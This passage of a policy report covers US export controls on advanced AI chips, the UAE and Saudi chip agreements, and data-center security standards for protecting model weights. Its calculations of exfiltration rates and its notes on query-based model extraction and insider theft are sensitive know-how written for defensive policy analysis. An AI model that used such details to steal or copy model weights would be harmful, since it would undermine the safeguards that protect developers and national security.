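The requirement can also apply to chips that an operator installed years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs BIS's authorization if it later starts using its chips to provide such access. Data centers that were already above the limit on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or risk losing future deliveries.

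BIS also reinterpreted its earlier rules. The 2023 control covered exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and many companies understood this to mean the buyer or recipient of the chips. BIS now maintains that the phrase has always included a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that violated the requirement under this reading to report themselves. An operator's suppliers may therefore have broken the rules with a deal that they, and probably their lawyers, considered legal at the time.

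This reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier position. WilmerHale quotes previous BIS guidance to cloud companies that providing computing power "would not be subject to the EAR", the US export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing that it needed new legal authority to control remote access.

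BIS can answer that the new license requirement applies to the export or transfer of a chip, which it clearly has the power to control, and that the customer's identity only determines whether the chip needs a license. That argument works well for a new shipment to a data center that already has Chinese customers. It is weaker when the chips stay in place under the same owner and only the customer changes, because BIS must then treat a change of use as a transfer.

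## What the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia promised and received

Two days after BIS announced the withdrawal of the Diffusion Framework, the United States and the UAE signed an AI agreement during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The same month, Saudi Arabia launched a state AI company, Humain, which announced plans to build large data centers with Nvidia chips. Without the framework's national allocations, both governments had to settle their chip supply directly with the Trump administration.

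### The US-UAE framework of May 2025

The United States and the UAE called their agreement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and summarized it in short public statements. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the United States would "facilitate" closer technology cooperation, including a data center with one gigawatt (GW) of power capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It would be the first part of a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The project would meet "robust US security standards", which the ministry did not list. The governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress. The group first met in April 2026, about eleven months later, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration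 for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

The American account, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), has more detail about who would use the campus. The department announced that the Abu Dhabi company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. The governments reserved the computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). They would also cooperate on stricter know-your-customer checks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further than the rest of the release and promised that American companies would operate the data centers.

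The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists two more Emirati commitments. The UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to U.S. regulations, including "strong protections" against diversion, and pay for data centers in the United States.

In these statements, the UAE made promises about its regulations, its customers and its money, but none is precise enough for an outsider to test. The American side promised less, saying only that it would facilitate the project. The statements don't give a number of chips or a date by which BIS would license them, and they don't commit the United States to continue supplying a finished data center.

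### The reported 500,000 chips a year

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. According to the version of the report in Malay Mail (2025), the agreement would last at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would receive 20 percent of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and the rest would go to US companies such as Microsoft and Oracle for data centers in the UAE.

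*US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Fortune, had given the same quota and one-fifth share for G42 two days earlier, also from unnamed sources. The two sides were still negotiating then, and the terms could change. Bloomberg estimated that G42 could buy computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. Under the Diffusion Framework, a single operator with national VEU status could have installed at most 320,000 H100 equivalents in the UAE by 2027, so the reported deal would have given G42 three to five times as much.

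The quota also allowed chip imports to grow much faster than the data centers being built to hold them. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes Humain's latest plan, which puts about 27,000 chips in 84 megawatts (MW), or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the entire 5 GW campus would hold about 1.6 million chips, only slightly more than the 1.5 million the UAE could have imported in the three years to 2027. Yet in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington expected only 200 MW in 2026, enough for about 65,000 chips. The estimate is rough because chips differ in their power use and US companies could also build elsewhere in the UAE. Still, in the first years, the supply of buildings and electricity would probably have limited imports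 more than the quota did.

### The matching investment

In March 2025 the UAE had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, four times the $35 billion that the White House reports for all Emirati direct investment in the country in 2023. The pledge may include loans and share purchases that do not count as direct investment, but meeting it would still require a huge increase.

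The AI agreement added a more specific duty, requiring the UAE to "invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the United States that are "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". If the Abu Dhabi campus reaches 5 GW, the UAE must fund or build at least another 5 GW in the United States. In the US government's view, this answers the complaint that chip exports move AI infrastructure abroad.

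The published wording does not specify how to count Emirati investment in American data centers. If an Emirati fund lends a tenth of a data center's cost, the UAE might claim the full capacity or only a tenth. It is also unclear whether the American half must come first. Core42, G42's cloud division, is expanding a site in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). The two sites would total 80 MW, less than half of what Al Otaiba expected in Abu Dhabi in 2026. But the Emirati state fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which need American data centers, and the governments have not explained whether such stakes count.

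In its July 2026 rule, BIS described the UAE as a source of foreign direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 figure of $35 billion unless BIS was counting money the UAE had only pledged.

### From the first licenses to the first deliveries

BIS issued the first licenses under the agreement in autumn 2025. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers with projects in the UAE, including Oracle. A US official told Bloomberg that the licenses came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). BIS evidently treated investment as a precondition for chips, although the governments' May statements had not made it one.

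The October licenses did not include G42, according to Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* (2025). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the company's approval to November 19. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. For G42, this was about a third of the 100,000 a year in the press reports.

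The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the requirements. BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" when the department announced the approvals, so some details may have been unsettled. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) quotes Al Otaiba welcoming the decision as "another milestone" in the partnership.

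In May 2026, a year after the signing, Al Otaiba announced that the first shipments of Nvidia chips had arrived. The National reported that he told a conference in Washington that the UAE was "all-in on American tech" and was not hedging. The US wanted this assurance, but not hedging leaves the UAE with no other supplier if its approvals lapse.

### The rule of July 2026

Every large chip delivery to the UAE needed a license until July 10, 2026, when BIS changed this requirement for selected recipients. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5.

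The main benefit of A:5 is an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military items, satellites, and equipment for uses such as oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also lifted restrictions on support for Emirati drone programs, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

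For most companies in the UAE, however, the promotion is partial. BIS confined STA to approved entities and kept the license requirement for advanced chips for everyone else. It approved three classes of recipient:

| Approved recipients | Advanced chips without a license | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
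| G42 (with its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

The approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations or government contractors. This limit is significant because the state owns many of the country's largest companies. The national oil company, for example, would still need a license to equip its own data center. Having G42 place the order would not remove the requirement, because the final recipient and all end users must be approved entities. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, therefore advises exporters to check every end user as well as the purchaser.

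The rule doesn't limit how many chips approved entities can buy. G42, previously capped at 35,000 chips, can now buy as many as Nvidia will sell it, at least until April 2027. American companies mainly gained speed. They previously had to wait for licenses that could take months and often came late, according to a Wall Street Journal report that also ran in Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Listed companies will also have to make fewer mandatory filings with the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, according to Egan and colleagues. This partly fulfills the May 2025 promise to ease Emirati investment.

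Other companies can apply to join the list by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the applicant and, if the secretary approves, begin adding it to the list. The secretary can approve the applicant for chips, for STA or for both.

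BIS will judge each STA application by US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". BIS gives no separate criteria for chips and does not explain what happens if the secretary misses the deadline. A universal VEU applicant under the Diffusion Framework could also hope for an answer within 30 days, but it knew in advance which security standards it had to meet.

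BIS appears to have put no data-center security standards in the UAE rule. The rule sets no requirements for buildings, networks or staff, and it does not require the recipient to report where the chips are. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so their entries do not identify a site. BIS notes that the eight American companies can now import thermal imaging cameras and similar items for their data centers without a license. This makes it easier to protect a site, but the companies do not have to buy the cameras to receive chips.

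Some security duties may still apply through the UAE's own program for approved organizations, the Regulated Technology Environment, or through the conditions on the November 2025 licenses. But BIS did not make the new approvals depend on either, and the rule identifies which companies may receive chips without specifying how they must guard them.

BIS kept its controls on particular uses and users, which are in part 744 of the export regulations and also apply to approved entities. In November 2026, it restricted remote access by Chinese-owned companies, a control that National Law Review explains is in section 744.24. G42 therefore appears to need authorization before renting more than 12 million TPP to such companies, even though it can import the chips freely.

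### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia began with a commercial announcement in May 2025, when it launched Humain and the company and Nvidia presented plans for data centers of up to 500 MW over five years. These would need several hundred thousand Nvidia chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026), and the first order was for 18,000. The chips still needed US licenses. Humain is effectively state-owned. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, holds 51 percent and the oil company Aramco holds 49 percent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

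Saudi Arabia also promised money. The White House credited President Trump with securing $600 billion there during the same trip. Its fact sheet on the Emirati deals mentions this figure without tying it to data centers, but describes the UAE's matching duty in detail.

Humain's approval for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s came six months later, on the same day and under the same stated conditions as G42's. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Washington at the time, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. The Commerce Department linked the approvals to "landmark" AI partnership agreements with both countries.

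By September 2026 Humain had opened a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips, with Saudi ministries and companies among its customers. It was also running a cluster of AMD chips. AMD gives Humain a second supplier, but the company still depends on Washington because AMD's chips need the same US approvals as Nvidia's.

In October Humain and Nvidia announced the 84 MW project with about 27,000 chips, again subject to US approval. Humain intends 50 MW of it, or about 60 percent, for an unnamed American customer. The project alone would use most of an allowance of 35,000 chips, before counting the chips Humain already operates. Humain's longer-term target is more than 6 GW by 2034. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, that would take more than 1.9 million chips, about 55 times the number in the November 2025 approval.

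Saudi Arabia has meanwhile fallen behind its neighbors. On November 23, 2026, Washington approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) calls the deal a "Super Intelligence" partnership, using the administration's term for AI. American-owned data centers in Qatar will receive up to 200,000 of the chips, and Qatar's state AI company, QAI, will receive the rest. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) compared this with the 35,000 authorized for each of Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The UAE figure is out of date because the July rule lifted G42's limit, but the Saudi figure still seems to hold, which means QAI alone can expect almost three times as many chips as Humain.

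Eight days before the Qatari approval, the UAE and Qatar joined seven other US partners in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which calls the protection of sensitive AI technology a "shared endeavour". The National did not list Saudi Arabia among the signatories. Nothing suggests that Washington withheld chips from the kingdom for that reason.

### The two deals side by side

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
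|---|---|---|
| Chips | Reported quota of 500,000 a year; 35,000 GB300 equivalents authorized for G42 in November 2025; no numerical limit for approved entities since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents authorized for Humain in November 2025; further purchases need US approval |
| Security terms | Published promises to prevent diversion, check customers and align regulations; unpublished conditions on G42's 2025 approval; apparently no data-center standards in the July 2026 rule | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" on Humain's approval, without published details |
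| Investment | $1.4 trillion over ten years, and US data centers at least as large as those in the UAE | $600 billion announced in May 2025 |
| Ownership terms | G42 and Core42 must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again | None in the Commerce Department's statement |
| Duration | Reported quota to 2027, perhaps 2030; approval of G42 and Core42 to April 6, 2027; no end date for the other approved entities | No end date in the Commerce Department's statement |
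| Published text | Government summaries of the May 2025 framework; the full July 2026 rule | The Commerce Department's statement on the chip approvals |

The UAE made more specific promises than Saudi Arabia and received far more, including a status for its company G42 that is written into US federal regulations. The position of Saudi Arabia's Humain depends on licenses and whatever terms BIS attached to them. But BIS also set an expiry date for G42's status and a requirement about the company's nationality, neither of which appears in the Commerce Department's published terms for Humain.

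Both countries rely on American companies wanting to build there. US companies were to receive four-fifths of the chips in the reported UAE quota, and an American customer will take more than half of Humain's new project. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) suggested that this might speed up homegrown development in the two countries. David Bach, the president of the Swiss business school IMD, told the newspaper that unpredictable US policy was a risk but also "a tremendous opportunity". Cooling firms and software developers have more reason for optimism than the owners of a 5 GW campus, whose main tenants would face the tax and whose chips would still come from the United States.

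### The dispute over the Emirati deal

Before the two governments signed the framework, opponents were already warning that the UAE's chips might reach China. They repeated the argument after the July 2026 rule, and some critics also objected to placing so much advanced computing outside the United States. Stricter security would address the concern about China but would do little for people who want the largest clusters in the United States, though the matching investment gives them part of what they want.

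Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been "a great partner with Iran", but that this did not show it could keep a data center secure. BIS's explanation of the rule lends his objection some support. The agency cites military cooperation, trade and investment at length. On technology protection, it points to the UAE's export control system and to the American officer who works with Emirati authorities on sensitive trade. Those measures help against smuggling through ports but are much less useful against an employee who copies model weights or a customer that hides its Chinese owner.

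Helping the United States against Iran won the UAE better access to chips, but the war also put data centers in the country at physical risk. The UAE at first lobbied Washington against attacking Iran, according to the Journal, but changed course after Iranian drones hit it harder than its neighbors. It then carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials used this record to ask the White House for a better export status, citing India, whose trade privileges had improved after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. Strikes in March had damaged two of Amazon's data-center zones in the UAE, and EnterpriseAM reports that Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that had been stored in only one of its zones there.

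Supporters of the upgrade see the fighting as evidence in its favor. An American official told the Journal that the UAE had shown itself to be a reliable ally by choosing to fight alongside the United States, and Al Otaiba said the decision advanced "decades of deep and dependable" cooperation. A government that has taken such risks for the United States may well be less likely to pass American technology to China. But the UAE's support in a war with Iran is only indirect evidence of how it would treat China, an important trading partner with which it is not in conflict.

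Critics in Congress have focused on an investment in a Trump family company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42 and led the country's campaign for chips. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, he and other investors agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale, one of the largest items in his disclosure for 2025.

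MGX is a second connection. The fund made its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a World Liberty digital currency designed to hold its value against the dollar, according to CNBC reporting in ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In the July rule, BIS said it "intends to favorably review" applications to export chips and servers to the UAE that involve MGX. The fund did not become an approved entity and still needs licenses, but BIS did not give a reason for singling it out.

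Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Lutnick to testify. At a House hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee he had not discussed chips for the UAE with members of the Trump family or executives of World Liberty, and called the rule one of the administration's most significant achievements.

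Kessler's answer covers only his own conversations, and Emirati officials had taken their request directly to the White House. But the payments and their timing do not prove that anyone traded chips for money. The war could also explain the upgrade in July, and the UAE had been lobbying for chips since the Biden administration. The conflict of interest is easier to establish than a bargain, because a president whose family received money from Sheikh Tahnoon leads the government that decides how many chips his company can buy. The sentence about MGX is the hardest part of the rule to explain by military cooperation.

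Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, responded to the security criticism by saying it was inaccurate that the company would relax its precautions now that it no longer needed licenses. He said Core42 would keep using the system it had designed with advice from the US government and Microsoft, which owns a minority stake in G42, and called that system "the gold standard". He also referred to an "intergovernmental assurance agreement" that the UAE had signed. If that agreement binds Core42, its security duties could continue without a license, but the July rule does not mention the agreement. BIS will have its clearest opportunity to test Al Kaissi's assurance if Core42 has to apply again in April 2027.

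## Security duties for data centers, chips and model weights

Core42's claim to have a "gold standard" is hard to judge because BIS left data-center security out of the July 2026 rule and the Commerce Department did not publish its conditions for G42 and Humain. The most detailed public standard for how an operator abroad should protect its buildings, chips and models is still the list of security duties for validated end users that BIS issued in January 2025. The list is in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations and was part of the Diffusion Framework. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

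### Buildings and networks

The Bureau of Industry and Security banned windows in the parts of a data center that house the servers. It also required either a roving patrol at all hours or intrusion sensors around the perimeter with a 15-minute response time, and it required the building to meet three provisions of a Defense Department construction code. A thief with the right tools could empty a server rack in less than 15 minutes, so a 15-minute response is adequate only if walls, doors and inner checkpoints delay an intruder for at least that long.

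For computer systems, BIS borrowed FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the program the US government uses to approve cloud services for its agencies. High is meant for the government's "most sensitive, unclassified data", according to a description quoted in Oracle's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025). FedRAMP takes its requirements from SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some controls are technical, such as blocking every program not on an approved list. Others govern staff, such as requiring two people to authorize a sensitive command.

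BIS added nine controls from the same catalog, including round-the-clock guards at entrances and practice break-ins. Operators also had to give model weights and proprietary training techniques the highest rating for secrecy, integrity and availability. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year.

### Transport, disposal and staff

Before shipping, the operator and the chip supplier had to agree on a security plan covering vetted carriers, a record of who held the shipment at each stage, protection against theft and tampering, and an inventory on arrival. The operator had 30 days to report a theft or loss to BIS. In a trading hub like the UAE, stolen servers could cross several borders before BIS learned of the theft.

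At the end of a chip's life, the operator had to wipe and dispose of it by a procedure that others could verify. BIS mentioned the framework's caps in this requirement. Without such a procedure, an operator could have written off working chips, then sold them or kept running them above its cap.

BIS based staff vetting on sanctions lists and past employers, not on nationality. Operators were to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, or for a company on the US Entity List, such as Huawei. People who had worked for other Chinese companies could qualify after further checks on their remaining ties. Past jobs counted equally no matter how long ago they were held. Because such checks can miss someone with a false résumé or an employee whom a foreign intelligence service recruits later, BIS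 also required an insider-threat detection program.

### The six-month rule for model weights

A thief can copy model weights without removing anything from the building. BIS therefore restricted where operators could keep the weights of controlled models. Outside the United States and the 18 partner countries, the data center's owner or operator had to be from one of those 19 countries. G42 could not have stored such weights in an Abu Dhabi data center that it owned and ran alone, but Microsoft could have stored them in its own there if the site met the security standards.

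The weights had to be on devices that no other organization used. The operator had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, and determine the rate of output that its legitimate use required. It then had to monitor the output and block anything above that rate. If the permitted rate would still allow someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that lets a customer send a prompt and receive an answer but not browse the machine's files.

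The weights of a leading model can take up about a terabyte, or one trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second

That is 63 kilobytes a second, a small fraction of the speed of a good home internet connection. It equals roughly 10,000 English words a second, enough to answer perhaps a few hundred users at once, so any popular commercial service would exceed it. BIS did not forbid faster interfaces, but in practice the rule would have pushed nearly all large services toward narrow interfaces.

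Rate limits on outgoing data work regardless of how an attacker got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. But a tight limit delays answers to legitimate users. The paper proposes compressing those answers, since text shrinks much more easily than weights do, so that operators can set lower limits with less delay for users.

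BIS's version applied the six-month test to each interface separately. Ten interfaces running at 60 kilobytes a second would each have passed, but an attacker who controlled all ten could have extracted a terabyte in about 19 days. A network limit also doesn't prevent an employee from carrying data out on a portable drive.

Attackers can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes how attackers send a model large numbers of queries and train a cheaper imitation on the answers. BIS required operators to secure their interfaces against extraction attacks, but these queries can look much like ordinary use.

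### Whether the standard would stop a state

China's intelligence services are far more capable than the criminals most companies prepare for. In 2024, RAND, a US research institute, introduced a five-level scale for the security of AI models. The talk *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI, describes Security Level 1 as protection against amateurs and Level 3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Level 5 (SL5) is for a model that a state has made a top target.

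*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed draft requirements for Security Level 5, written with advice from security staff at AI companies and former US officials. The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

| | BIS guidelines for validated end users | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
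| Connection to outside networks | Allowed, under FedRAMP High controls | None |
| Data leaving systems that hold weights | Rate limits, and a narrow interface if the weights could leak within six months | A hardware-enforced limit, low enough to make stealing the weights infeasible |
| Response to an alarm | 15 minutes | 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, 15 if it is in approved containers |
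| Unescorted access | Staff who pass checks on sanctions and past employers | Staff with the highest internal clearance, always in pairs |

BIS's standard is closer to careful commercial practice than to SL5, and the chips' own protections do not make up the difference. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that Washington approved for G42 and Humain, the feature that isolates a model's memory depends on the server's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial chip makers do not design these protections to withstand physical attack. A bribed technician with access to the rack has therefore already passed the main defenses.

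IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, draws on 21 experts and also concludes that new AI data centers are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. It describes sites outside the West as especially vulnerable. The neglected dangers include attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and suppliers who tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. BIS had required operators to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment, but operators could still have bought a compromised cooling system from China.

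The consulting firm Gladstone AI reached a similar conclusion in 2025, finding that neither existing data centers nor AI developers could prevent a state from stealing weights, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. War on the Rocks (2025) highlights Gladstone's claim that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center. That claim is about sabotage, and a site that is easy to disable could still be hard to steal from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) more cautiously concludes that data centers "may be unable" to withstand the best-equipped attackers. These are mostly expert judgments, since companies rarely publish the results of their security tests.

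Operators can get much stronger protection if they are willing to give up convenience. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators could already build SL5 facilities for running finished models, using proven technology such as one-way data links. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response. A commercial campus in Abu Dhabi with thousands of changing customers could hardly operate under those limits, though an operator might build one such facility inside it for the most sensitive models.

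NIST guidance may eventually replace BIS's list. The July 2026 draft covers the computing environment but leaves the perimeter, building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to separate work. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley says the final guidance may enter procurement rules and contracts. BIS could also refer to it in chip licenses, which would give operators in different host states the same published target.

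### The industry's objection to the cost

Oracle, which builds data centers in the Gulf, objected that BIS was applying a standard for sensitive government data to ordinary commercial data, and that the rule "shackles" approved companies to BIS "in perpetuity". The trade group TechNet accepted the need for security conditions. Its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) asked for clear security standards in place of limits on computing power. It also asked that compliance cost less than the alternatives, because foreign buyers would otherwise have a reason to choose Chinese technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) similarly complained about burdensome requirements in its comments to BIS.

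Oracle's objection is persuasive for a data center that runs a retailer's website or a bank's customer service, but much weaker for one that holds model weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars. IAPS points out that companies tend to spend too little on security because others, including the public, bear part of the damage from a breach, and that building protection in from the start is cheaper than adding it later. A host state planning a 5 GW campus therefore has reason to settle the security standard before construction, even if the first tenants do not need all of the protection.

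Some critics of the Diffusion Framework wanted to keep its security provisions. In a letter to the administration, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, called the rule overly complicated and burdensome but urged that its replacement impose "strong, robust security requirements" on overseas facilities.

### The UAE's regulated technology environment

G42 runs its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security measures that grew out of Microsoft's minority investment in the company. Al Kaissi told the Aspen Security Forum that the system's design followed from the UAE's intergovernmental assurance agreement, The National reported. He said it has a physical part, meant to keep the chips from being diverted, and a "logical" part, which controls access to the computer systems.

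G42's website lists access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of regulated systems from others. BIS covered broadly the same subjects in 2025, but it required annual certification against NIST SP 800-53. G42 says only that its controls align with standards "including NIST SP 800-53 principles", and a company could follow those principles and still lack many of the standard's controls.

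The US government has partly backed G42's account. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department called the environment "already operational" and promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* reported that the environment had approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

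Outsiders can confirm that the system exists and that Washington has endorsed it, but they can't tell how well it works. Neither government appears to have published the assurance agreement, and G42's description includes no test results and does not name an assessor. G42 also plans to give authorities a continuous view of where its chips are and who uses them, but in April 2026 the State Department said the company was still "exploring" this.

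Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a guard schedule would help a burglar. Publishing the security standard that G42 has to meet would do little harm, and BIS published the standard for validated end users in 2025. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing the requirements that Washington attached to the G42 and Humain approvals.

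### What an operator cannot do alone

BIS addressed its guidelines to companies, but an operator needs the host government's help with several of them.

| Danger | What the operator can do | What only the host state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders | Build barriers, install sensors and hire guards | Send police, make arrests and prosecute |
| Disloyal staff | Check references, monitor systems and require two people for sensitive tasks | Search criminal and security records |
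| Seizure of the chips | Erase the weights and encryption keys | Refrain from seizing them and stop its own agencies from doing so |
| Demands for data from the host's agencies | Encrypt data, log access and contest demands where the law allows | Limit those agencies' powers by law |
| Drones and missiles | Strengthen buildings and keep copies elsewhere | Provide air defense |

BIS required operators to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips", but the host government is the party best able to seize them. A company could erase the model weights before soldiers reached the servers, but it could not stop the soldiers from taking the hardware. Only a commitment by the state itself would address that risk.

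Demands for access may be harder to handle than seizure because they can be secret. A ministry could order an operator to copy a customer's data and forbid it to tell anyone. In the UAE, the national security adviser controls G42, so the company would have to defy its controlling owner to refuse. A law limiting government agencies' access would help, but the United States would still have to trust the Emirati government to obey it.

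Staff vetting also depends on the host more than BIS's guidelines suggest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the most capable states and suggest that companies may need help from the US government. But an operator in Abu Dhabi would need records from the Emirati authorities and, for foreign workers, from their home countries. Washington would then be relying on another government's judgment about who may enter the server hall.

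### What the Iran war did to Gulf data centers

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon's guards, fences, cameras and alarms could not stop a drone. A building that met every requirement in BIS's 2025 guidelines could have suffered the same damage.

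Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, so that one can take over if another fails. The zones are all within 100 kilometers of each other, a distance that protects against a local fire or power cut but not against a country firing at the whole area. Banking apps and company services in the region went down.

More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. Over 130 services remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five at each site. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). The Journal's September report describes damage and repairs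 there, which is inconsistent with total destruction.

The damaged sites were ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centers are usually much larger and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so the planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi could represent $250 billion or more in one place. They are also harder to back up safely. Keeping copies of a model's weights in many buildings is the best protection against bombing, but it conflicts with the best protection against theft, which is to keep them in very few. The rate limits that stop a thief would also slow an evacuation of the weights. At 63 kilobytes a second, moving a terabyte out of a threatened site would take six months, so the operator would need a copy elsewhere before an attack or a secure way to carry the drives out.

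Companies have reacted to the danger in different ways. By September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus, where it was to be the first tenant. Microsoft was still building a 200 MW data center in the emirate, and Microsoft and Amazon still planned to open sites in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. The UAE, which generally has strict rules on keeping data in the country, let some organizations move their data abroad while Amazon made repairs.

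Emirati officials have suggested building data centers underground and placing drone defenses near them. Building underground would add to an already enormous cost. The state could promise to provide drone defenses, but not that they would always work. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles toward the UAE during the war, and a few were enough to put Amazon's sites out of service for months.

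## Checking who uses the chips

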